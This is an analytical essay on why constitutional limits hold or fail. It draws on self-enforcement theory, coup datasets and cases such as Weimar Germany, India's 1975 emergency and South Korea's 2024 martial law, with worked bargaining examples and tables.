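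Medieval Venice fits this account well. Its early doges, elected for life, had almost no formal limits on their power, yet every doge who tried to become a dictator failed. These doges usually moved against the great clans, which had their own forces and organizations and usually stopped them. After a mob killed a doge in 1172 over a disaster in Byzantium, the leading families took over the choice of doge and ran the administration through councils. They gave officials short terms and overlapping powers, and chose nominating committees by lot, with no more than one member from any family. After the last attempted takeover, in 1355, executioners with swords followed the doges in official processions to show that the doges too were under the law.

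The other Venetians did less well. Their assembly had once elected the doge, but by the end of the thirteenth century seats on the Great Council had become hereditary. As long as the leading families needed ordinary people to man the fleet, they organized overseas trade so that everyone gained from it. As the families' control grew, they used that trade to enrich themselves. Venice kept its rulers within limits for centuries, but most of the population lost its political rights during that time.

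González de Lara and colleagues tell English history in a similar way. The Crown already depended on nobles and towns to fight, judge and collect taxes before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced the king and strengthened its own position. Edward I brought the towns into Parliament in 1295 and accepted its right to approve taxes, and by the seventeenth century kings were so short of money that they sold titles. Many economists date secure property in England from 1688. If property had been insecure until Parliament won, the Civil War of the 1640s should have moved land prices and interest rates, but González de Lara and colleagues say it didn't. They add that some of the worst abuses of property in English history came after 1688, when Parliament could take from people it didn't represent.

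The price evidence is the strongest part of their case, because the two theories predict different things. It is far from a clean test, since prices from the 1640s are patchy and buyers may have expected a short war. Their modern examples, which they call casual observation, are weaker. They say soldiers defeated Spain's 1981 coup attempt by refusing to follow their rebellious officer, but most accounts give much of the credit to the king's televised order to the army, which showed every officer what the others were likely to do.

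Administrators also have a coordination problem. A whole ministry can stop an illegal policy by refusing to carry it out, but a clerk who refuses alone loses a job. In Dragu and Polborn's model (*The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, 2013), officials' choices depend partly on what they expect their colleagues to do and partly on whether they expect to be punished for abuses once the ruler has lost power. A human rights law can help in both ways, even under a ruler who despises it, because officials can use it to judge which orders could get them into trouble later.

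The administrative account therefore applies Weingast's game to a smaller group, administrators who work in the same buildings and whom the ruler can't replace quickly. This makes it more plausible that they could act together, but it also makes the protection depend on the ruler continuing to need them. A conscript army increases that need, and machines able to do the administrators' work would reduce it.

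### The American bargain, 1787 to 1877

The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, was not self-enforcing. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (2011), describe a national government with no reliable revenue of its own and almost no way to enforce its measures. Each state did better by leaving the costs to the others. The Constitution drafted in 1787 gave the national government more power. This created a danger for the slaveholding states, because a government that could collect taxes might one day be strong enough to attack slavery.

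Weingast (2002), in *American Civil War Project*, argues that the South would not have joined the Union without protection for slavery. The framers left property law to the states and allowed fugitive slave laws. They barred Congress from ending the import of enslaved people before 1808, and restricted direct taxes so that Congress couldn't tax slavery out of existence. They also counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting House seats, which gave the South more representatives even though enslaved people could not vote. The Fifth Amendment then required compensation when the government took private property.

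Weingast doubts that all of this together would have stopped a determined antislavery majority. On his account, the most important protection was the balance between free and slave states. This balance was part of the constitutional order but was not written into the Constitution, so a researcher comparing constitutional texts would not find it. By 1796 there were eight free and eight slave states, and Congress then admitted new ones in pairs until 1850. Equal numbers in the Senate gave each section a veto over national laws, so Northern politicians had little reason to mount attacks on slavery that were bound to fail.

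Each expansion westward threatened the balance between free and slave states. Politicians settled the crises of 1818–20 and 1846–50 with compromises, but the crisis that began in 1854 ended in war. Weingast gives two reasons why they couldn't compromise again. The cotton boom had made enslaved people so expensive that slavery was no longer profitable in the West, which left few places that could become slave states. Mass immigration from the late 1840s also made the North larger, and the voters who decided national elections had less sympathy for the South. Democratic leaders tried to bring in Kansas as a slave state and failed.

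Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to stop the spread of slavery but leave it alone where it existed. Slaveholders had no way to make him keep the second part of that promise, and he couldn't bind the presidents who came after him. Weingast concludes that the slaveholders had good reason to feel threatened. Eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded.

The timing fits this explanation poorly. California joined as a free state in 1850 without a matching slave state, leaving 16 free states to 15 slave states. Weingast treats that year's compromise as preserving the balance, but Minnesota and Oregon had raised the count to 18 to 15 by 1859. The South therefore stayed for ten years after losing its equal vote in the Senate. Northern Democrats who voted with it may have preserved its veto in practice. Even in 1861, the Republicans would have lacked a majority in either house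 of Congress if southern members had kept their seats. Slaveholders must therefore have feared what would happen later, rather than anything Lincoln could do at once.

Mittal and Weingast conclude that, apart from slavery, American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800. The Civil War ended slavery as a source of division, and self-enforcing democracy returned, for white men, after the Compromise of 1877. Under that deal, which settled a disputed presidential election, the Republican Rutherford Hayes became president and federal troops stopped protecting the Republican state governments in the South that relied on Black voters. White politicians in the North and South could now lose an election without fearing for their property or their social order.

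They achieved this partly by abandoning about four million people freed from slavery. The Fifteenth Amendment had barred states since 1870 from denying the vote because of race, but southern states found ways to do so while the amendment stayed in the text. Effective federal enforcement came only with the Voting Rights Act of 1965. A Black farmer in Mississippi in 1900 lived under the world's oldest written national constitution but could not rely on it for a vote or a fair trial. Survival tables also show no break in 1861, although the Civil War killed more than 600,000 people.

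### When power shifts

The slaveholders' fear of the future is an example of a general problem. James Fearon and Robert Powell, political scientists who study the causes of war, explained why two sides may fight even when both know a peaceful deal would leave them better off. If one side is about to become much stronger, it can't credibly promise to keep the deal afterwards. The declining side may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

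In a simplified example, two sides divide one unit of wealth each year, and each values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit this year. The wealth from all years is then worth 10 units today. A fight permanently gives the winner all the wealth but destroys 20 percent of it, so winning is worth 8 units. For the declining side, fighting is therefore worth 8 units times its chance of winning.

The rising side, which will end up the stronger, makes the offers. This year it can hand over at most the whole unit. Next year it will offer only enough to prevent a fight, which is 8 times the declining side's chance of winning by then. Seen from today, that is worth 0.9 × 8, or 7.2, times next year's chance. The declining side fights now if

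8 × (this year's chance) > 1 + 7.2 × (next year's chance).

If one side's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.60 to 0.55, fighting is worth 4.8 to it and peace can be worth up to 4.96, so the two sides can reach a deal. If its chance is about to fall to 0.10 instead, peace is worth at most 1.72, so it fights. From a starting point of 0.60, the largest one-year fall that allows peace is about seven percentage points.

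Fighting is wasteful for both sides. A settlement that gave the declining side 4.8 would leave the rising side 5.2, while fighting gives the rising side an expected 3.2. The rising side would be willing to promise that settlement, but most of what it promised would come due after it had become strong enough to refuse. A constitution can solve this only if something still makes the rising side keep its promise once it is stronger, as the Senate balance did for a time.

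A slow decline avoids the fight, for example if the declining side's chance of winning starts at 60%, drops by five percentage points a year, and settles at 5%.

| Chance this year | Chance next year | Value of fighting | Most that peace can offer | Share it receives this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 4.80 | 4.96 | 0.84 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 3.20 | 3.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.60 | 2.08 | 0.52 |
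| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.36 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.36 | 0.04 |

Peace can be worth more than fighting in every year, so the decline stays peaceful. The declining side does well for a while because the rising side has to pay it not to fight while it still can. Once the declining side has lost its power, the payments stop and it gets 4 percent of each year's wealth. If its chance of winning had stayed at 0.60, it would have received 48 percent every year.

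The peaceful case may be more worrying for anyone relying on the law to protect property. Without a coup, the stronger side could make every change through lawful amendments and taxes, and the constitution would still count as unbroken in a survival table. The weaker side would never have been better off fighting, so it would have no obvious moment to resist.

The example assumes that the stronger side takes everything it can. It would take less if it cared about the weaker side or still needed its work, as the great families of Venice needed sailors. The example also assumes that both sides know the odds exactly. Real opponents often disagree about who would win, which can start a war that would not happen if both knew the odds.

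The American case fits the model only loosely. The North's advantage in population grew over decades, and the model predicts peace when one side's relative strength declines as slowly as the South's did. It can account for the war only if secession was about to become much harder under a hostile president, or if southern leaders overestimated their chances. Both are plausible. But nobody measured the South's chance of winning in 1860 and in 1861, and without those figures it is too easy to choose a rate of decline that makes the model predict war.

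### Whether the theory can predict a failure

We can't explain why a constitution lasted by calling it self-enforcing if our only evidence that it was self-enforcing is that it lasted. Mittal and Weingast come close to this problem when they call American democracy self-enforcing "but for the issue of slavery", since it collapsed over slavery. Almost any failed constitution would look self-enforcing if we ignored whatever destroyed it.

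Leeson and Suarez do better because they compare a charter that failed with one that held. But they knew both outcomes before judging whether each charter met the conditions, and phrases such as "sufficiently clear" are vague enough that this knowledge could have influenced their judgment. A stronger test would have people judge whether many constitutions met the conditions at adoption, without knowing how long each one lasted. Statistical studies of constitutional lifespans come closer, though they mostly measure features of the text and the country rather than what each group expected to gain from obeying.

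The simplest version of the theory partly failed in laboratory tests. Messages that should have made no difference reduced abuse considerably, and repetition, which was supposed to make resistance possible, was far from enough. The experiments support the basic point that people resist when they expect others to, but they also suggest that rights depend on some people being willing to defend others even when they lose by it.

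A more basic obstacle is that Weingast's game has several equilibria. The same payoffs can support a ruler who respects everyone or one who robs A for ever. To predict which will happen, we need to know what people believe about each other, and those beliefs can change overnight. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that they don't yet know how to build a legal order where none exists, after two decades of mostly failed attempts in poor and post-communist countries. If the theory could reliably identify what was missing, some of those attempts should have gone better.

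This explanation is more useful for judging which changes are dangerous. A constitution should become more fragile when a powerful group loses its veto or gives up hope of winning another election, or when a ruler finds a way to govern without the people who could once refuse to cooperate. An observer can check for these changes before the constitution fails.

Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina, a defender of slavery, did make such a forecast in the American case. In March 1850 he warned the Senate that the balance between North and South was gone and that the Union could not survive unless the North restored it. California joined as a free state that September, and South Carolina seceded in December 1860. Calhoun identified the danger correctly, but for ten years a reasonable observer could have concluded that he was wrong. The theory would not have dated secession any better, because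 it doesn't predict how long a group will stay after losing its protection.

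## Coups, emergency rule and suspended constitutions

A coup is the most visible way for a constitutional order to break down, and it happens on a known date, unlike the slow loss of a veto that Calhoun warned about. Coups have become much rarer since the 1960s, but this is limited reassurance for anyone relying on the law, because the most widely used count leaves out incumbents who seize more power than the rules allow. Such leaders now end more democracies than soldiers do, often starting with powers the constitution gave them.

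### Two counts of coups

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts by soldiers or other state insiders to remove a country's leader. They classed 227 as successful because the perpetrators held power for at least seven days. That threshold is admittedly arbitrary, but it excludes cases such as the Soviet coup of August 1991, whose leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days and then lost.

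Powell and Thyne started from 14 earlier lists of coups. Merging the duplicates left 1,259 alleged coups, and they rejected nearly two thirds of them. They found no evidence that 171 had happened. Another 167 were mostly plots and rumours with no visible move to take power, and 153 were attacks by rebels from outside the state. Plots are especially hard to count because a government can invent one as an excuse to arrest its opponents. Powell and Thyne also removed 52 *self-coups*, in which a country's existing leader seized illegal power.

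The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a register at the University of Illinois, is much broader.

| | Powell and Thyne | Cline Center |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1950–2010 | 1945 to early 2026 |
| Successful coups | 227 | 472 |
| Failed attempts | 230 | 408 |
| Plots | Left out | 281 |
| Self-coups | Left out | Included |
| Seizures by rebels | Left out | Included |

The extra years explain little of the gap. *coups and regimes*, an online research draft, gives updated Powell and Thyne totals of 491 attempts and 245 successes. A companion draft, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, dates those successes to 1950–2024. The Cline Center still has almost twice as many successes over nearly the same period, so most of the difference must come from what each group counts as a coup. For example, a president's move to shut parliament and rule by decree can appear as a successful coup on only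 one of the lists.

The Cline total also grows for reasons unrelated to current events. According to the Cline Center's version history, its two large updates of 2025 and 2026 added 161 events. Of these, 66 were cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 came from another research group's list. A reader comparing the 2024 and 2026 totals could mistake the increase for a wave of coups, but most of the added events were old.

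The narrow definition gives more consistent counts. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) counted 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 in *Coup leaders*, close to Powell and Thyne's figure. That agreement may not last, because Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that substantial revisions to their data were coming.

### Fewer attempts, similar odds

Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Twelve coups succeeded in 1963 and another 12 in 1966. Powell and Thyne's count averages 7.5 attempts a year from 1950 to 2010, but only about 3.5 a year in the last decade of that period. Subtracting their original totals from the updated ones leaves 34 attempts for 2011 to 2024, or about 2.4 a year. This figure is rough because the updates may have changed some older entries. The number of independent states more than doubled after 1950, so the risk to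 any one country fell faster than the number of attempts.

Coup attempts have become less common, but their success rate has not fallen in the same way. Between 2003 and 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. By the same subtraction, 18 of 34, or about half, succeeded from 2011 to 2024.

The risk is also uneven. The 491 attempts since 1950 average about one per country every 25 years, but the eleven most coup-prone countries in *coups and regimes* account for 154 of them, nearly a third. Bolivia alone had 23. Europe had 12 attempts in the six decades to 2010, four of them successful.

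Coups became more frequent again after 2020, mostly in Africa. allAfrica's *The Coup Costs More Than the Corruption It Claims to Fix* lists seizures of power in six African countries, and Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa* adds Madagascar in October 2025. Myanmar's coup, a second coup in Mali and the November 2025 coup in Guinea-Bissau bring the total to eleven.

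| Date | Country | Who lost power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Mali | President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta |
| February 2021 | Myanmar | Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government |
| May 2021 | Mali | The interim government set up after the 2020 coup |
| September 2021 | Guinea | President Alpha Condé |
| October 2021 | Sudan | The civilian half of a transitional government |
| January 2022 | Burkina Faso | President Roch Kaboré |
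| September 2022 | Burkina Faso | Paul-Henri Damiba, leader of the January coup |
| July 2023 | Niger | President Mohamed Bazoum |
| August 2023 | Gabon | President Ali Bongo |
| October 2025 | Madagascar | President Andry Rajoelina |
| November 2025 | Guinea-Bissau | President Umaro Sissoco Embaló |

Some lists add Chad, where officers installed the late president's son in April 2021. Eleven successful coups in nearly seven years is about 1.6 a year, less than half the average for 1950 to 2010. In their August notice, Powell and Thyne flagged only one event from 2026, a failed attempt in Niger on 29 August.

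### What officers expect of one another

In most coups only a small part of the army moves at first, and the rest decides the outcome by joining, resisting or waiting. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that the other officers care most about ending up on the winning side and avoiding a fight within the army. He based this on his own dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on about 300 hours of interviews with coup participants, many of them in Ghana.

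Suppose an officer commands a battalion that neither side strictly needs, and faces these payoffs:

| | The coup succeeds | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| The officer joins it | +2 | −10 |
| The officer stays loyal | −3 | +1 |

If p is the officer's estimate of the chance of success, joining is worth 2p − 10(1 − p) and loyalty is worth −3p + (1 − p). Joining is better only when p is above 11/16, or about 69 percent. The calculation leaves out the officer's opinion of the president because one battalion won't change who governs. An officer should therefore stay loyal even to a hated president if the coup looks likely to fail, and may join a coup against an admired one if it looks likely to succeed.

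Coup plotters try to make success look certain before it is, which Singh calls "making a fact". They send scarce troops to a radio station with no military value because a calm announcement that the army has taken over reaches every barracks at once. If the announcement raises everyone's estimate of the coup's chances from 50 to 75 percent, the coup does become likely to succeed. A broadcast from the president, alive and giving orders, can have the opposite effect.

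Senior commanders have an advantage in a coup because they can use the normal chain of command and call meetings without arousing suspicion. In Singh's data, attempts from the top of the army succeeded about two thirds of the time, while those from the lower ranks succeeded less than a third of the time. But rank alone isn't enough. The Soviet plotters of 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but they let Boris Yeltsin appear on television standing on a tank, and they looked nervous at their own press conference.

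The 2026 coup attempt in Niger came from lower in the ranks. Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, writes in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that the participants included frontline soldiers from the south-west, where the army has had some of its heaviest losses to Islamist insurgents. They fought forces loyal to the military government for several hours in the capital. Russia said its troops helped to defeat them, according to allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026). If so, some of the government's defenders weren't trying to guess what other Nigerien officers would do.

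General Abdourahamane Tchiani led Niger's 2023 coup and justified it by the elected government's failure to stop the insurgency. The war got worse under him. Ben Hammou argues that this gives junior officers the same complaint against Tchiani that he used against his predecessor.

### Why one coup makes another more likely

After a successful coup, every officer knows that the army will accept one, which raises p in the example above before the next plot begins. The coup may also remove the courts and legislators who would have made the next seizure riskier, and the new ruler can't easily argue that taking power by force is wrong. Burkina Faso's two coups of 2022 were eight months apart.

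About seven in ten African countries that had one successful coup later had a second, according to allAfrica's article on the costs of coups, which draws on 222 attempts in 53 countries between 1960 and 2024. The median time to the next coup also got shorter with each one.

Some countries would have repeated coups even if one coup did not make another more likely, because poor countries with divided armies are more prone to them. Londregan and Poole tried to separate the two explanations in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), using data on 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. They found that a past coup still raised the risk of another after they allowed for income and economic growth. Income also had a large effect. No study can measure everything that makes an army rebellious, so they probably somewhat overestimated how much one coup raises the risk of another.

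Countries with a history of coups can stop having them. Ghana had five successful coups between 1966 and 1981 and has had none since. South Korea's last military seizure of power was in 1979–80.

### How democracies end

Many coups remove dictators, so the number of coups is a poor measure of how often constitutional limits fail. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, classified how each failed democracy ended. He counted a case as a coup if armed forces helped remove an elected government by using or threatening violence, and as an *incumbent transformation* if an elected leader undermined democracy from inside, most often by abolishing or rigging elections.

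| Measure of democracy | Starts in | Coup | Incumbent | Invasion | Civil war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | Early 1800s | 44% | 49% | 8% | – |
| Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy | Early 1800s | 51% | 39% | 10% | – |
| Freedom House | 1972 | 23% | 76% | – | 1% |

The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding. Incumbents account for a far larger share of endings in the Freedom House data partly because its ratings begin in 1972 and so miss the coups of the 1960s. Treisman also counts a fall from "free" to "partly free" as an ending on that measure, and a government can cause such a fall by harassing newspapers without cancelling an election.

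Some of the classifications are debatable. In Panama in 1951, the president dissolved parliament and threw out the constitution, and the army then removed him. Treisman attributed this to the incumbent because the president moved first. In a similar sequence in Guinea, President Condé used a new constitution in 2020 to get a third term, and soldiers overthrew him the next year.

Treisman found that elected leaders were responsible for a growing share of recent democratic failures mainly because coups had fallen sharply. If coups end 2 percent of democracies each year and elected leaders end 1 percent, leaders are responsible for a third of failures. If coups then drop to 0.25 percent and nothing else changes, leaders are responsible for 80 percent of failures, although they are no more dangerous than before and the total risk has fallen from 3 percent to 1.25 percent.

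The decline in coups is reassuring, but it has done little to reduce the risk that a lawful president will stop obeying limits, and property owners have as much to fear from that as from a military coup.

### Germany, 1930 to 1933

Most constitutions allow a government to set some limits aside in an emergency. Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president suspend seven basic rights, including the protection of property, and issue whatever measures were needed to restore public order. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, could cancel any such measure by majority vote, but Article 25 allowed the president to dissolve the Reichstag.

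In March 1930 Weimar Germany's last government with a parliamentary majority collapsed over unemployment insurance. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning as chancellor without a majority. When the Reichstag rejected Brüning's budget in July, he had Hindenburg issue it by decree. The Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, as it was entitled to, and Hindenburg dissolved it the same day. He then reissued the measures while there was no parliament to cancel them.

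That choice made the Reichstag's veto nearly useless. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, who had voted against the decree in July, now tolerated Brüning's decrees because another election might give the Nazis even more seats. Between 1930 and 1932, the number of laws the Reichstag passed each year fell from 98 to five, while the number of emergency decrees Hindenburg signed rose from five to about sixty.

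Brüning depended on the Reichstag's toleration, which his successor, Franz von Papen, did not have. In July 1932 Papen used Article 48 to remove the elected government of Prussia, which had three fifths of Germany's people and a large police force. The Prussian ministers sued but did not otherwise resist. In October the constitutional court ruled partly in their favor but did not return them to power.

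Hindenburg made Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. After a fire destroyed the Reichstag building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended all seven rights "until further notice" and let the national government take over the states. Police and Nazi auxiliaries arrested thousands of Communists and other opponents. The Nazis and their nationalist allies then won a narrow majority in the election of 5 March.

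On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. The act allowed the cabinet to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. The government had kept out all 81 Communist deputies, and some Social Democrats were in custody or in hiding. Even if every absent deputy had voted no, 444 of 647 votes would still have been just over the required two thirds. Nazi stormtroopers stood in the hall while the other parties voted, and the Catholic Centre Party accepted promises from Hitler that he did not keep.

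The Enabling Act of 1933 was to expire after four years, and it protected the existence of both houses of parliament and the powers of the president. But Hitler's government abolished the upper house in February 1934 and merged the presidency with Hitler's own office that August. The government also renewed the act each time it was due to expire.

Nobody formally repealed Germany's 1919 constitution, and a researcher looking only for a repeal or a coup would find neither in 1933. The breakdown is also hard to date, because the July 1930 dissolution was probably lawful and the Prussian takeover was lawful in part. By the time the government was plainly breaking the rules, it controlled the police and had locked up many of the people who might have resisted.

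### India, 1975 to 1977

India's emergency began with a court case against the prime minister. On 12 June 1975 the Allahabad High Court found Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice in her 1971 campaign, cancelled her election and barred her from office for six years. On 24 June a Supreme Court judge let her stay on as prime minister during her appeal but not vote in parliament. Opposition leaders called for her to resign.

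Late on 25 June 1975, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi asked President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed to declare an emergency on grounds of "internal disturbance". He signed before the cabinet met. During the night, the police arrested opposition leaders and officials cut the power to newspaper presses in Delhi. Ministers approved the emergency the next morning. The constitution permitted an emergency on this ground, so Ahmed's signature was enough to change what the police were allowed to do.

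Gandhi's party used its large majority in parliament to amend the constitution so that courts could not review the emergency or, later, the prime minister's own election. It also postponed the election due in 1976. The government held more than 100,000 people without trial during the emergency, and officials under pressure to meet quotas carried out about eight million sterilizations in 1976–77, many of them coerced.

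Several high courts ruled that prisoners could still challenge their detention. On 28 April 1976 the Supreme Court overruled them by four votes to one. The dissenter, Justice H. R. Khanna, was next in line to become chief justice, but the government passed him over, which showed other judges that resisting it could harm their careers.

On 18 January 1977 Gandhi announced an election and began releasing her opponents. Historians disagree about why. She may have expected to win, since censorship had left her with little honest information, or she may have wanted to restore her reputation as a democrat. Her party fell from 352 seats to 154, and she lost her own seat. The government lifted the emergency on 21 March, and an opposition coalition took office three days later.

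The new parliament made it harder to declare another such emergency. Its 1978 amendment replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for an emergency and required the cabinet's advice in writing. It also prevented future governments from suspending the right to life and personal liberty. But in the same amendment, parliament lawfully weakened the protection of property by removing it from the list of fundamental rights, so owners lost protection while the constitutional order was being restored.

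India's recovery is encouraging, but it depended heavily on Indira Gandhi's decision to hold an election. She had suspended the constitutional limits herself, Parliament had supported her throughout, and the Supreme Court had given way. But soldiers and officials obeyed the election result, and Gandhi was willing to leave. It isn't clear who would have stopped her if she had postponed the vote for another year.

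### South Korea since December 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had been blocking his budget and impeaching his officials. He said he was acting against "anti-state forces". The army issued a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's. But under Article 77 of the constitution, a president must end martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it.

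To end martial law, 151 lawmakers then had to reach the chamber. Soldiers and police blockaded the building, and lawmakers pushed past them or climbed the fence while crowds gathered outside. At about one in the morning, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's party. His cabinet lifted it before dawn, about six hours after it began.

Yoon did little to win over the people whose help he needed. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports testimony that he simply informed the 11 cabinet members he had called to his office, and the Seoul High Court found that he failed to call nine others or told them too late. He also ordered commanders to drag lawmakers out, according to the Constitutional Court, but soldiers in the building were slow to use force. When the court removed him from office on 4 April 2025,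 it attributed the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

His removal took four months and was harder than the first night suggests. The first attempt to impeach him failed on 7 December because most of his party walked out. The second succeeded a week later with 204 votes, four more than it needed. In January his security service used human chains and barbed wire to keep investigators from arresting him. Lee Jae Myung, the opposition leader, won the June 2025 election.

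The criminal cases continue. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence* reports that a court gave Yoon five years in January 2026 for obstructing the cabinet's deliberations and his own arrest, an appeals court raised this to seven in April, and the Supreme Court upheld the seven-year sentence on 9 July. Another court sentenced him to life in February for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and Anews' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026) gives 26 January 2027 as the date of the ruling on that appeal. He is also appealing a 30-year sentence for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law.

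On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the 15-year sentence of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, and sent the case back to a lower court. The justices held that martial law had been unconstitutional and accepted that some of Han's actions after the declaration showed intent to subvert the constitutional order. But a majority found that prosecutors had not proved he called a cabinet meeting before the declaration in order to help Yoon. They said the seriousness of the crime did not justify relaxing the principles of criminal law, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. Han remains in detention. The ruling is good evidence that the constitutional order is strong, because the court applied the usual standard of proof to a man on the losing side. Such safeguards give losers less reason to fight.

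Yoon could not dissolve South Korea's legislature in response to a vote, as Hindenburg could dissolve the Reichstag. The legislature also had an opposition majority, which India's did not. But lawmakers had to get over a fence to vote, and the constitution couldn't guarantee that they would. The same constitution could easily have failed if the troops had arrived an hour earlier or obeyed more eagerly, so the case shouldn't make us too confident about the next attempt.

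Yoon already held office, so his attempt falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup. Their count, the most widely used, would therefore omit the best-known failed attack on a rich democracy's constitution in recent years.

### Emergencies and term limits across many countries

*Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, compares years with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It finds that democracies were 75 percent more likely to decline during a state of emergency. If the usual chance of a decline were 4 percent a year, for example, the chance during an emergency would be 7 percent, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

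Part of that 75 percent increase may come from the crises themselves, so the effect of the legal powers alone could be a good deal smaller. Governments declare emergencies during wars, riots and economic collapses, any of which could weaken democracy even if the government took no special powers. Statistical controls help only if they capture how severe each crisis was, which is hard to do. The finding does rule out the view that emergency rule is generally a harmless pause.

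Term limits are a cleaner test of whether leaders obey the constitution, because everyone knows the day the president has to leave. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), by Mila Versteeg and four co-authors, studied 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards. At least a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay in office. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did.

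Almost none of the presidents who tried to get around term limits openly ignored the constitution. About two thirds of the attempts involved amending it. Other presidents adopted a new constitution and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted, as Condé did in Guinea. Others asked judges to reinterpret the limit. In Bolivia, voters refused in 2016 to let Evo Morales run again, but the constitutional court ruled the next year that term limits violated his human rights. Some picked a loyal successor they hoped to control, or delayed the election.

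About a third of presidents' attempts to stay past their term limits failed. Versteeg and her co-authors found that widespread popular resistance was usually the reason, and that courts seldom stopped a president. Colombia's Constitutional Court did so in 2010, when it blocked a referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe. In Burkina Faso in 2014, crowds set fire to parliament as it prepared to vote on extending Blaise Compaoré's 27 years in power, and he fled.

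The importance of protest fits the theory that a clear rule helps people resist together. However, the study cannot show how many presidents left on time because they expected resistance and how many wanted to retire. The two-thirds success rate also covers only presidents who tried to stay. Those with a good chance of succeeding are more likely to try, so a president chosen at random would probably do worse.

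### What a low count of coups can tell us

Coups have been so rare for so long in Western Europe and North America that the risk of a military takeover there is probably low. This protects those countries' economies as well as their politics. allAfrica's article on the costs of coups estimates that a coup reduces economic growth by 4 to 5 percentage points in the year it happens.

A single country's record of avoiding coups is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a country has gone 80 years without a coup, its risk could have been as high as 3.7 percent a year, because at that rate it would have about a 5 percent chance of avoiding a coup for 80 years. We need evidence from similar countries to justify a lower figure. Before the coup of September 1973, Chile had gone four decades without a successful one, and many Chileans considered their army professional and obedient.

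Singh's theory gives another reason to be cautious about the count of coups. A country can go decades without a coup attempt just because its officers expect one to fail, and a disputed election or a lost war can change that expectation within days. The count would not reflect the change until someone attempted a coup.

The larger gap concerns rulers whom nobody overthrows. In April 2002, a coup attempt removed Hugo Chávez, the elected president of Venezuela, for about two days before loyal soldiers defeated it. The coup's defeat did not protect business owners, because Chávez went on to expropriate hundreds of businesses. In 2009 he also won a referendum that abolished his term limit.

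## Which conditions go with long life

In 1999, Venezuela's legislature stood in the way of an ordinary amendment, so Hugo Chávez oversaw a new constitution that gave presidents a longer term. In 2009 he ended his term limit by amendment, and the constitution stayed in force. A table of how long constitutions survive therefore shows an ending in 1999 and none in 2009.

The difference between a constitution's text lasting and rulers following it also complicates most research on which constitutions last. Written constitutions have lasted much longer where they are easy to amend, but this partly reflects how researchers count endings, and it doesn't show that rulers followed the rules. National income, which drafters can't write into a constitution, is the best-supported predictor of whether a democratic order survives, as opposed to its text.

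### Obeying, bending or discarding

Elkins and colleagues assume that an executive will sometimes want more power than the constitution allows. The executive can keep to the limits, change them through an amendment or a favorable court ruling, or discard the constitution by replacing or suspending it. Other officials and citizens then decide whether to punish an executive who oversteps.

To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose the extra power is worth 10 to the executive in ordinary times and 20 in a crisis. The bargaining needed to pass an amendment subtracts 3 from that value under a flexible constitution and 18 under a rigid one. Discarding the constitution takes no bargaining, but there is a 40 percent chance that others will resist successfully, in which case the executive gains nothing and loses 20.

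| | Obey | Amend | Discard | The executive's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times, rigid | 0 | −8 | −2 | Obeys |
| Ordinary times, flexible | 0 | 7 | −2 | Amends |
| Crisis, rigid | 0 | 2 | 4 | Discards |
| Crisis, flexible | 0 | 17 | 4 | Amends |

The rigid constitution restrains the executive until the crisis and then ends, while the flexible one survives but lets the executive gain power both times. Elkins and colleagues acknowledge that easy amendment may tempt some executives to overstep who otherwise wouldn't. Stronger enforcement would also change the executive's choice. If resistance in the crisis had a 60 percent chance of success, discarding the rigid constitution would be worth −4, and the executive would amend it instead, despite the difficulty.

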